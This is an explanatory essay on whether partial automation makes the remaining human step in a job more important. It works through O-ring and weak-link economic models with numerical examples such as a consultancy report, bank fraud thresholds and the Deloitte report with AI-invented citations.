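# Does partial automation raise the stakes of the remaining human judgment?

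## What it means for the remaining judgment to carry more weight

In partial automation, machines do some of the steps in a job or process and people do the rest. For example, a bank's software screens card payments and a clerk decides the doubtful ones, or a hospital's software marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist signs the findings. As machines take over more steps, the human part tends to shrink to a decision at the beginning, a check at the end, or both. Economists, engineers and psychologists disagree about whether the remaining human part matters more than it did when people did everything. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using "matters", "check" and "judgment" in different senses.

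### One job and its steps

Suppose a consulting firm writes a report for a ministry on welfare rules. A consultant and the client agree on the question the report must answer. An AI system searches the literature, gathers the data, runs the analysis and writes a draft with references. A partner in the firm reads the draft and signs it.

Something close to this happened when the consulting firm Deloitte used generative AI to help produce a $290,000 report on welfare for the Australian government. The 237-page report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee. According to an earlier Fortune (2025) story, the errors came to light when Chris Rudge, a researcher outside the firm, came across a book supposedly written by a Sydney law professor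 on a subject outside her field and knew at once that something was wrong.

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) illustrates this with radiology. Reading a scan is one task, but the radiologist's job also includes comparing the scan with the patient's history, deciding how urgent the case is, telling others about it and signing off the report. When tasks are done in order, "step" is a handier word.

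Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyse a job much like the consultant's. A data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. A step is manual when a person does it without AI, augmented when AI helps and a person verifies the output, and automated when the output goes unchecked into the next AI step. In their example, AI does the three middle steps as an "AI chain", and the person verifies only the draft. They assume that checking the draft takes the same effort whether AI did only the drafting or the analysis as well, although the longer chain is less likely to have produced a correct result. That assumption is generous to automation, because a partner who wanted to be sure that the cited papers exist and that the analysis used the right data would have to go back through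 the earlier steps.

### How tasks depend on one another

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would all do the other 10 per cent. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that the last tenth may become a better and more productive job, or the job may just shrink and need fewer people. Which of these happens depends largely on how the tasks relate to each other.

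Two tasks are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. In the ministry's report, a second search of the literature can make up for a hasty first one. Two tasks are complements when doing one well raises the value of doing the other well. A careful analysis, for example, is worth very little if the consultant has chosen the wrong question. Alex Imas's essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives an everyday example of complements, a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe.

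The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which a firm shifts its mix of two tasks when their relative cost changes by one per cent. A high σ means that the firm can easily replace the more expensive task with the cheaper one, and a σ of zero means that it needs the two in fixed proportions. The important threshold is 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ below 1 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a study of how much automation has contributed to American economic growth. Every task is then essential, and if one is scarce, total output can be no larger than that task's output, even with an unlimited supply of all the others. They call such tasks weak links.

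Suppose the firm's work consisted of only two tasks, framing questions and drafting answers, with σ at 0.5. Ten units of each yield five units of finished work under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Ten times as much drafting raises this to about nine, but no amount of drafting can raise it above ten, the amount of framing. With σ above 1, there would be no such ceiling, and enough drafting could make up for having no framing at all.

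### When one failed step spoils the whole

Quality matters as well as quantity, since a ministry that wants one good report gains nothing from ten poor ones. The standard way to think about quality, the O-ring theory, is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart little more than a minute after launch in January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint between two segments of the right solid rocket motor, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. It found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. The main engines had run normally until their fuel supply failed, but this could not prevent the loss.

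The seals were rings known as O-rings. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used them to name a kind of production in which a mistake in any one task can destroy most of the product's value. Without the terms for capital and the size of the workforce, his formula is:

Y = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here Y is the value the firm can expect, V is the value of the product when every step goes perfectly, and each q is the quality of one step, meaning the share of the full value that the product keeps, on average, after that step. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the step perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 per cent, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5 per cent. The Deloitte errors may have reduced the product's value without ruining it, since the firm maintained that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations,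 and it refunded only part of the fee.

Multiplication is harsh on long processes. Ten steps at 95 per cent each give 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent of full value. Had each step contributed its own separate tenth of the value, the same ten workers would have delivered 95 per cent. Nor can the firm buy its way out with numbers, because Kremer rules out replacing one good advertising copywriter with two mediocre ones. (He was mainly interested in what follows for wages and for which workers end up in the same firm.)

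Two technical points affect how well the formula applies to AI. A product of qualities has an elasticity of substitution of 1, the borderline case, but quality has a ceiling, so once nine steps are perfect, they cannot improve further to make up for the tenth. Kremer also assumes that mistakes in different steps are independent. One AI system that does nine steps may well break this assumption, since misreading the question can affect the search, the analysis and the draft. When errors are concentrated in the same few reports, more of the other reports are intact than the formula implies.

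### Three measures of stakes

Setting aside the partner's signature for now, we can divide the work on the report into ten steps, one of which is the consultant's choice of question. A perfect report is worth $100,000, each step has its own probability of success, q, and any failure ruins the report. The stakes of the consultant's step can mean at least three things: the value of doing the step slightly better, the share of all failures that come from it, and the total loss that depends on it. The table gives all three for four versions of the firm.

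| Who does what | Gain per report if the consultant's success rate rises by 0.1 percentage points | Consultant's share of all expected step failures | Monthly loss if the consultant gets every question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all ten steps at 95%; one report a month | $63 | 10% | $63,000 |
| Machines do nine steps at 99%, the consultant does one at 95%; one report a month | $91 | 36% | $91,000 |
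| Machines do nine steps at 99%, the consultant does one at 99.5%; one report a month | $91 | 5% | $91,000 |
| Machines do nine steps at 90%, the consultant does one at 95%; five reports a month | $39 | 5% | $194,000 |

When good machines take over and the consultant works as before, the stakes rise on every measure. People usually have this case in mind when they say that automation makes the remaining human decision more important. In the other two rows, the measures move in different directions. If the consultant uses the time saved to choose questions more carefully, the value of a further small improvement stays at its new, higher level, but the consultant's share of the failures falls to half its level before automation. If the machines are worse than the people they replaced but fast enough for five reports a month, a small improvement in any one report is worth less, because the other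 steps are more likely to ruin that report anyway. The loss that depends on the consultant still triples. The firm might choose this arrangement anyway, since five such reports bring in about $184,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for the single report that people wrote by themselves.

For a single report, the value of a small improvement and the total loss differ only by a constant factor. They diverge in this example only because the number of reports changes. This will often happen in practice too, since a firm that makes reports cheaper to draft will often want to sell more of them.

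### Producing a part and checking the whole

The consultant's choice of question is a producing step because it makes its own contribution to the report, which cannot be good without it. The partner's reading is a checking step, in which the partner accepts, corrects or rejects what the machine has made. The O-ring formula applies directly to the consultant's step but not to the partner's, because a check adds value only when there is something wrong to find.

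Better machines therefore make the consultant's good question more valuable and the partner's careful reading of each report less valuable, because less goes wrong between the two. With nine machine steps at 95 per cent, the drafts have lost 37 per cent of their value on average before the partner opens them, even if the consultant has made no mistake. At 99 per cent, they have lost about 9 per cent. With flawless machines, the question would reach its maximum value and the reading would be worth nothing. The partner's total exposure can still grow if the firm sends out many more reports, and nobody else may catch an error that the partner misses.

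The decision to launch Challenger was a kind of check. The Presidential Commission called it flawed. The people who made it did not know about the recent history of trouble with the O-rings, or that the contractor had at first advised in writing against a launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers kept objecting after their managers had changed their minds. If the seals had worked in the cold, the same badly informed decision would have done no harm.

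In practice, the person who signs off on work often does some checking and some producing. A partner is checking when she looks up references and producing when she rewrites the recommendation. Whether a firm's "human in the loop" has become more important may depend on which of these the person spends the day doing.

### Prediction and judgment

In everyday speech, "judgment" covers all of this, but economists who write about AI often use the word more narrowly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate judgment from prediction. Prediction uses known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment is determining how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. A bank would hardly need judgment if it knew for certain which payments were fraudulent, but when it is unsure, it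 has to know the cost of refusing an honest customer and the cost of approving a thief's payment.

To put invented numbers on their example, suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $480 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 4 per cent chance of fraud. If the lost goodwill is $120 instead, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, so a payment that the machine gives a 10 per cent chance of fraud would be refused in the first case and approved in the second. In the ministry's report, AI might estimate how many eligible people would lose support under a stricter rule, but somebody still has to decide how much that harm matters relative to the money saved.

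The 2019 chapter assumes that only people can judge, because AI had no way to work out what people value. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb relax their earlier assumption in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). They divide judgment into opportunity judgment, the ability to see where work could be improved, and payoff judgment, the ability to know which action suits a situation, and they treat generative AI as a source of some of each. In their model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment, but they raise the value of payoff judgment only if people do not cut back their own effort so far that the output suffers.

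Some jobs require little scarce judgment even before automation. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) discuss a study of call-centre staff in which an AI tool made novice and low-skilled workers 34 per cent more productive but barely helped experienced ones. They infer that the job's skill was mostly in predicting the best reply to a customer, which the tool could do just as well.

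Much of a final reviewer's work is not judgment in this sense either. Whether a law professor wrote a certain book is a question of fact, and Rudge needed to know her field to spot the false reference. His views on welfare policy were irrelevant. Partial automation can leave the same person to weigh outcomes and catch invented footnotes, though someone excellent at the first may be poor at the second.

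There are four main positions on whether the remaining human step carries higher stakes. David Autor, in a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that the remaining human links become more valuable when machine steps become more reliable, cheaper or faster. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can give the remaining steps more of their time. Researchers who follow Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work, a line that *The Last Human Gate* (2026) takes up, note that automation can leave people with the difficult monitoring, and they expect people to do it worse. Reliability engineers regard the human check as one safeguard among several. These positions differ on three questions of fact: how strongly the tasks in real jobs depend on one another, how often people catch the errors that automation passes on, and what happens to reviewers' time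 and skill.

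## The case that stakes rise because every step must succeed

Autor's claim that human links gain value as machine links improve follows from Kremer's O-ring formula with a little calculus. If the value of the ministry's report equals V multiplied by the qualities of ten steps, a small improvement in the consultant's step raises that value in proportion to the other nine qualities:

∂Y/∂q₁₀ = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₉

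The value of a little extra care from the consultant depends on the value of a perfect report and on how well people or machines do the other nine steps, but not on the consultant's own quality. An improvement in any of those nine steps makes the consultant's care more valuable. Economists call this a positive cross derivative, and most of the results in Kremer's paper come from it.

### Ten steps, nine of them automated

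Suppose that people used to do all ten steps, each with a 95 per cent success rate. Machines now do nine of them, while the consultant still chooses the right question 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for machines with different success rates per step, with V set to 1. The 95 per cent row also describes the firm before automation.

| Quality of each machine step | Value of the consultant's quality | Consultant's share of failures | Average value of the report |
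|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.39 | 5% | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 36% | 0.87 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 85% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.95 |

Two steps can fail on the same report, so assigning each step a share of the failures requires a convention. Taking logarithms turns Kremer's product into a sum, in which each step adds −ln q to the total loss. The consultant adds 0.051. Nine machine steps at 99 per cent add 0.010 each, or 0.090 together, so the consultant accounts for 36 per cent of the total. This measure also does not depend on how finely the work is divided. Kremer remarks that a waiter's job can count as one task at 0.97 or as three at about 0.99 each, and the loss is nearly the same either way.

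The share rises from 10 to 85 per cent when the machines reach 99.9 per cent, although the consultant gets as many questions wrong as before. This share is mainly useful for deciding where to look for improvement. With machines at 99.9 per cent, a flawless consultant would add 5 percentage points to the average value of the report, and flawless machines would add less than 1. With machines at 90 per cent, a flawless consultant would add only 2 points, and flawless machines would add 58.

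### Bad machines lower the stakes

Automation raises the value of the consultant's care only if the machines do the other nine steps more reliably than people did. Machines that succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time are less reliable than the people they replaced, and the value of the consultant's care falls from 0.63 to 0.39. Consultants at a firm that uses such machines for their speed are right to feel that their effort makes less difference than it used to.

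Kremer describes the same effect in economies with bottlenecks. If the quality of work halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output and the value of quality in every other task both fall by 75 per cent. Workers in those other tasks then have less reason to train, so average skill falls further. Kremer was thinking of poor countries, but a firm could cause the same effect by using an unreliable AI system for two of its ten steps.

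### The ceiling on each report

Even perfect machines can raise the value of the consultant's care only up to a limit. In the ten-step example, that value rises from 0.63 to 1.00, an increase of 59 per cent. For a report worth $100,000, adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the consultant's step succeeds was worth $63 when people did everything, and is worth at most $100 with automation.

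The stakes can rise further when the process was long and unreliable to begin with. With fifty steps at 95 per cent reliability, the value of quality in any one step starts at only 0.08, so it could rise about twelvefold if automation made every other step perfect. But such a process loses 92 per cent of its value on average, and few firms would have run it with people. Anyone who thinks automation has made a human decision ten or a hundred times more important therefore needs a reason other than the machines' reliability.

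Volume is the obvious candidate. If machine steps that succeed 99 per cent of the time let the firm produce twenty reports a month instead of one, an extra 0.1 points of success on every report is worth about $1,800 a month, or 29 times the original $63. Better machine steps account for a factor of 1.45 and the extra reports for a factor of 20.

Reach has a similar effect on the total but a very different one on each decision. If the consultant chooses a question separately for each of the twenty reports, on average one report goes wrong each month, which costs about $91,000. If the consultant instead writes one template question for all twenty, nothing goes wrong at this step in nineteen months out of twenty, but in the other month the firm loses its whole output, about $1.8 million. The average loss is the same, but the stakes of choosing the template are twenty times those of choosing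 a question for one report.

Software makes decisions of this kind common. When a bank chooses a threshold for refusing card payments, the software applies that one choice to every payment it scores. A clerk who used to judge payments one at a time could make many mistakes without any of them costing much.

Better machines may also change what the firm tries to make. In Kremer's model, firms choose how many tasks a product involves. A maker of video recorders could build a basic player for $150 or an $800 machine with a timer, a remote control and automatic removal of commercials. The complicated product is worth more if everything works, but more can go wrong with it. Firms with better workers therefore choose more complicated products. Kremer uses this result to explain why rich countries make aircraft and poor countries make textiles.

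Kremer's condition for the best number of tasks, n, is that −ln q equals B′(n)/B(n), where B(n) is the value per task of a perfect product. If B grows with the square root of n, the best product has about ten tasks when every step has a quality of 95 per cent, and about fifty at 99 per cent. Quality in each step is then worth nearly eleven times as much, almost entirely because the product is worth more. The square root is only an illustration, and he was writing about workers' skill. Still, a consulting firm with reliable machines might well take on a study it would never have attempted with people alone, and then the consultant's choice of question would matter far more than the table indicates.

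### Who gets to do the remaining step

The positive cross derivative also affects who works with whom. For example, say two firms need two workers each, and of the four workers available, two succeed 90 per cent of the time and two succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the good workers are together, the firms produce 0.81 and 0.36 of a full product, or 1.17 in total. If each firm has one good worker and one weak one, they produce 0.54 each, or 1.08 in total. Competition puts the good workers together. A firm that already has one good worker gains 0.27 by replacing the weak one with a good one, while a firm with two weak workers would gain only 0.18, so the first firm can pay more.

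In Kremer's equilibrium, every firm employs workers of a single skill level, and wages rise steeply with skill. If capital is left out, a worker's wage is proportional to q to the power n, where q is the worker's quality and n is the number of tasks. In a ten-task industry, a worker with a quality of 99 per cent earns about 51 per cent more than one at 95 per cent, partly because the better worker has better colleagues. Kremer offers this as one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

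Machines can take the place of good colleagues. Replacing a consultant who is 95 per cent reliable with one who is 99 per cent reliable is worth about $2,500 a report when people do the other nine steps with 95 per cent reliability. The gain is about $3,700 if machines do those nine steps with 99 per cent reliability, and about $1,500 if they do them with 90 per cent. So if some firms have better AI systems than others, the best consultants should end up working with the best systems. This reason for sorting disappears if every firm can rent the same system.

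However, high-stakes work does not necessarily pay well. Gans notes that when technology removes the most demanding part of an occupation, more people can do the rest, and wages may fall even as employment rises. The final check on a machine's work could be very valuable to a firm and still pay badly if many people can do it well.

Kremer also mentions cases where the basic formula fails. An orchestra may depend more on its violinist than on its cellist, so the value of the step left for a person depends on which part the machine has taken. In a cockpit, one pilot may serve as the other's backup. The cross derivative is then negative, because a better first pilot needs the backup less often. A person who only stands by in case a machine fails is in the same position as the backup pilot, and better machines make that person's skill less valuable on an ordinary day.

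### Late mistakes and finished work

So far the order of the steps has made no difference. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a ruined item and stop spending effort on it. His example is Rembrandt's workshop. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. The most skilled workers take the last stages in such production, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. The economist Joel Sobel had already shown this in a similar model.

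A worker of quality q takes one unit from the previous stage and, with probability q, turns it into something worth p. Otherwise, the worker ruins it. Raising q by one percentage point therefore adds one per cent of p on average, and p is higher at later stages because more work has gone into the item. Suppose a prepared canvas is worth 100 guilders and a finished painting 1,000, and one painter succeeds 99 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. If the better painter is preparing canvases while the other finishes paintings, swapping them brings in an extra 0.09 × 900, or 81 guilders a painting. Kremer thinks the same logic helps explain why diamond cutters and car workers, who handle expensive inputs, earn high wages.

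This seems to support the common view that the last human decision matters most, since automation often leaves people at the end of the process. But the result depends on some conditions that automation can remove.

Early mistakes do less damage than late ones only if people notice them early. If a consultant writing a report for a ministry chooses the wrong question, and nobody notices until the ministry reads the report, the mistake wastes all the later work and does as much damage as one on the last page. When mistakes stay hidden until the end, the order of the steps doesn't matter and Kremer's basic formula applies.

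For the stakes to rise, the earlier stages must also be hard to repeat. A partner might rewrite the recommendation, notice that the rewriting has made nonsense of the draft, and throw the draft away. The loss is large if three analysts spent a month on the draft, but small if an AI system can produce another overnight for a few dollars. Automating the early steps cheaply therefore reduces the loss from a late mistake, as long as someone notices it before the work leaves the firm. This doesn't help a surgeon, or managers deciding whether to launch a shuttle, because nobody can run the earlier stages again after the last one has gone wrong.

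The theory describes a last step that adds something to the product. In Kremer's example, Rembrandt checked his assistants' work and then painted the face and hands. The result about late stages applies to the painting. A partner who only accepts or rejects a draft can destroy finished work only by rejecting a good draft, and the loss is greater the later this happens. If the partner accepts a bad draft, they fail to stop a loss that began elsewhere, and its size depends on what the ministry does with the report. A checking step's position at the end therefore matters mainly because nobody checks the work afterwards.

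### From one product to the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link idea to whole industries, looking at amounts of work instead of the quality of a single product. In their model, the tasks are complements, but people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm gives the task to whichever does it more cheaply.

In the example of framing and drafting with σ at 0.5, framing is the human task. When the firm has ten units of each, one more unit of framing adds about 0.25 units of finished work. After drafting has grown tenfold, an extra unit of framing adds about 0.83, and with unlimited drafting it would add 1. The value of the human contribution rises and then levels off, much as in Kremer's model, although the ceiling here is four times the starting value. If the firm pays for each task according to what the last unit adds, the tenfold growth in drafting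 raises framing's share of the revenue from half to 91 per cent.

The same logic limits what further progress in the machines can do. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the extreme case in which some tasks, accounting for a share s of the economy, become infinitely productive while everything else stays as it was. Output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer in the March 2026 version of their paper. If σ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists find hard to estimate.

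Their history of the American economy leads to a related conclusion, that most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks from slowly improving people to machines. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Yet if firms had stopped moving new tasks to machines in 1950, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between then and 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

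These figures depend on how many tasks firms automated in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out. If automation was half as fast as the tool estimated, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The claim that bottlenecks have shaped the past seventy years of growth requires the larger figure, although the theoretical point about bottlenecks does not.

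### A small task that fails

Weak links also mean that a failure can reduce output far more than a comparable improvement raises it. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) reports figures from Jones and Tonetti, taken from the blog Marginal Revolution, for tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP. If these tasks become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1 per cent, but if they become ten times less productive, it at first falls by 68 per cent.

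The standard formula for such a model reproduces the larger figure when σ is 0.2 and nobody can move people or equipment between tasks. If a task accounts for a share s of output and the amount done is multiplied by m, total output is multiplied by:

[(1 − s) + s × m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With s at 0.01 and m at 10, the gain is about 0.25 per cent. With m at 0.1, the loss is about 68 per cent. The other 99 per cent of the economy limits output when the task improves, but the task itself limits output when it collapses. The table gives the results for other values of σ and for a milder failure in which the amount done halves. The last column shows the loss if people and equipment can move freely to the failing task.

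| σ | Gain from a tenfold rise | Loss from a halving | Loss from a tenfold fall | Loss from a tenfold fall once inputs have moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 3.4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2% | 2% |

The loss of two-thirds of output therefore depends on a very low elasticity and a very short period. With σ at 0.3, the value in the March version of the paper, the loss is 39 per cent. It falls to about 8 per cent with σ at 0.5 and about 2 per cent with σ at 1, which is roughly the size of the gain. Estimates of σ differ enough that any of the first three rows is worth taking seriously.

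The loss depends even more on whether people and equipment can move to the failing task. At a σ of 0.2, raising that task's share of the economy's people and equipment from 1 to 6 per cent shrinks the loss from 68 to about 6 per cent. This shift may take minutes, months or years. A firm can ask any analyst to help with a backlog of data entry, but it cannot train an air traffic controller in a week. How long a failure lasts and who can step in therefore matter as much as how closely the tasks depend on each other.

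An economy cannot lose more than everything it produces, so Neely goes too far in calling the failures unbounded, but his examples are good. In November 2026 a newly installed router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the American aviation network with data, which led to a nationwide halt to departures. Days later, Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, and more than 1,000 flights left late while crews used manual workarounds. The calculation is presumably a tiny part of the cost of a flight, but an airline cannot run its timetable without it.

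Kremer's formula implies an even larger loss for a single product. If the quality of one step falls to a tenth of its former level, the product loses nine-tenths of its value, however little the step costs. Kremer allows any step to spoil the whole product, whereas Jones and Tonetti weight tasks by their share of output. Kremer's version suits a part such as the O-ring, a cheap component of an expensive shuttle. The weighted version is more plausible for a national economy, because a country makes many products and most of them still work when one fails.

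The calculation is the same for any essential task, whether a person or a machine does it, and a tenfold collapse is more likely in an automated one. A software system that twenty firms use can fail for all of them in an afternoon, but their consultants are unlikely to all become ten times worse at choosing questions in the same week, unless there is a strike or an epidemic. At Delta, people's work mattered very little while the machine ran and became vital when it failed. The asymmetry is therefore a stronger argument about people who can take over from a machine than about people who do the last step on a normal day.

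### Slow benefits and fast risks

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, yet an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Large gains will not come until machines can do nearly all of the tasks.

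Forecasts differ on how long that wait will be. In the March version of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, puts growth in his fastest scenario at 13 per cent but predicts at least 30 per cent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones imagines. If that is right, the period in which people do the last few essential tasks, and in which weak links make their work valuable, may be short.

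Jones has since joined Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. In an author's note to a Chinese translation of the essay, *AI与我们的经济未来*, Jones (2026) writes that the company approached him when the paper was already in proof, and that from 30 June 2026 he would be on leave from Stanford University and the National Bureau of Economic Research as a paid employee of Anthropic. The essay's argument thus predates the job. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is his later work for the company's research institute. Its scenarios range from a modest one, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, to an extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 per cent a year.

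Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Automating most of a bank's work brings only modest gains while people still have to do the rest. But an AI system with superhuman skill in software engineering might be enough for an attacker to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory, and such a system could exist long before AI can do most other jobs.

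This changes whose judgment carries the higher stakes. In Kremer's model, the consultant's choice of question becomes more valuable because machines have improved the steps around it. In Jones's argument, the stakes rise for whoever guards an essential link, such as a bank's security engineer or the person who controls access to dangerous viruses. Better tools for attackers are enough to raise those stakes, even if AI has not taken over any of the guard's own work. Defenders can use AI too, so the net effect depends on how quickly they find and repair weaknesses compared with how quickly attackers exploit them, which the weak-link model does not predict.

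## The case that the remaining work improves because people can concentrate on it

In the calculations so far, the consultant has usually done the remaining step as before. But someone who no longer has to search the literature or draft the text has more time to think about the question, and may choose a better one. In Gans and Goldfarb's model of automation, which is built around this focus effect, handing tasks to machines can improve the product even when the machines do them worse than the worker did.

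### Ten steps and a hundred hours

A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity, which is the same for every task. Output is the product of all the qualities, as in Kremer's theory. For any task, the firm can also rent a machine that costs r and does the task at a fixed quality θ.

Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best by giving every task the same time. (Nine hours on one task and eleven on another give a product of 99, while ten on each give 100.) Before automation, output is therefore:

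Y₀ = (a × h / n)^n

After machines take over k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k:

Yₖ = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Comparing the two shows that output rises if:

θ > (a × h / n) × ((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

The first bracket is the quality the worker used to achieve on each task. The factor after it is below 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task, so the machines can be somewhat worse than the worker was.

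Suppose a consultant used to write the ministry's report alone, spending ten hours on each of ten steps. In the table, machine quality is a percentage of the consultant's old quality.

| Steps handed to machines | Hours for each remaining step | Output rises if machine quality is above | An extra hour of work is worth more than before if machine quality is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 39% | 43% |
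| 5 | 20 | 50% | 57% |
| 9 | 100 | 77% | 100% |

Handing one step to a machine frees ten hours, which improve each of the other nine steps by 11 per cent. Together these gains multiply output by 2.6, so output does not fall even if the machine works at only 39 per cent of the consultant's quality. The minimum quality needed rises as machines take over more steps, because fewer steps benefit from the extra time and more of the output depends on the machines.

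The last column is a stricter measure. When the consultant did everything, 1 per cent more time improved each of the ten steps by 1 per cent and raised output by about 10 per cent. With one step left, 1 per cent more time raises output by only 1 per cent. If the machines reach 90 per cent of the consultant's old quality on the other nine steps, output nearly quadruples, but an extra hour of the consultant's time is worth about 60 per cent less than before. Getting the remaining step wrong now causes a larger total loss because much more output depends on it, but doing it slightly better is worth less because the machines do the other steps worse than the consultant did.

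### Why firms automate several tasks at once

In this model, a firm cannot decide about each task separately, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. If the machines match the consultant's old quality, automating the first task adds 1.6 times the original output, and automating the fifth adds nearly 11 times the original output. Automating the seventh reduces output, because by then the consultant has 25 hours for each of the four remaining tasks and does them much better than a machine would.

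A firm can therefore adopt several machines at once even if machines improve gradually. Suppose renting each machine costs twice the value of the consultant's original output. The firm rents none until machine quality passes about 80 per cent of the consultant's original quality, and then it rents four at once, although renting only one would lose money. The rent in this example is unrealistically high, but so are the gains, because the model puts no limit on how good the consultant's work can become.

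Demirer and colleagues offer another explanation for bundled adoption, which doesn't require people to use their freed time well. A person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps, so adding a neighbouring step to the chain saves a separate check or some manual work. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation, to avoid interrupting the chain. Small improvements in AI may then change little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, at which point the firm gives AI several steps at once. Demirer and colleagues find that steps done by AI tend to be adjacent, and that similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. This pattern fits their explanation more directly than the focus effect, which doesn't explain why automated tasks would be neighbours.

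### From better output to better pay

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks and automation raises their value. Autor made an earlier version of this argument in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). His version needs only the machines to do their steps better, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's model the person's own work improves too. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, added labour quality to a standard model of automation and found that automation raises the returns to skill on the remaining tasks.

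Autor's main example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers also grew, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The number of tellers each branch needed fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent, partly because of deregulation. Banks also began to use tellers to sell credit cards, loans and investments.

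The teller example supports complementarity better than it supports the focus effect. Tellers took on a larger selling role rather than mainly using the freed hours to do their old remaining tasks more carefully, and a teller who was good at counting cash but bad at selling would not have gained much. Autor makes this point and adds that newcomers can hold wages down if many people can do the remaining work. When house prices rose, for example, so many people became estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before.

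Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* (2015) raised a different objection, that Autor may have confused average and marginal products. More output per worker does not by itself mean that an additional worker or hour is worth more. In the example of the consultant with one step left, output per consultant rises almost fourfold while the value of an extra hour falls by more than half. Pay might still rise if the consultant can bargain for a share of the larger output, but the model does not guarantee it.

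The same reasoning leads Gans and Goldfarb to criticise exposure indices, which they expect to overstate displacement. These indices estimate how much of a job AI could do by adding up the job's exposed tasks, so a job with nine exposed tasks out of ten scores 90 per cent. If the tasks are complements, however, the worker may still work a full week, spending all of it on the tenth task and producing something better.

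They are right that a linear index misses this, but such an index can also understate the risk to a job. Imas's essay compares management consultants, whose jobs combine at least seven or eight distinct tasks, with long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving. The consultants have more exposed tasks, yet one successful technology could eliminate the drivers' jobs. Job losses also depend on demand. If a factory's ten workers each make ten calculators a day instead of one, and customers want no more calculators than before, the factory needs only one worker. An index can therefore exaggerate the damage to a particular job and still be roughly right about how many people lose their jobs.

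### When quality reaches its ceiling

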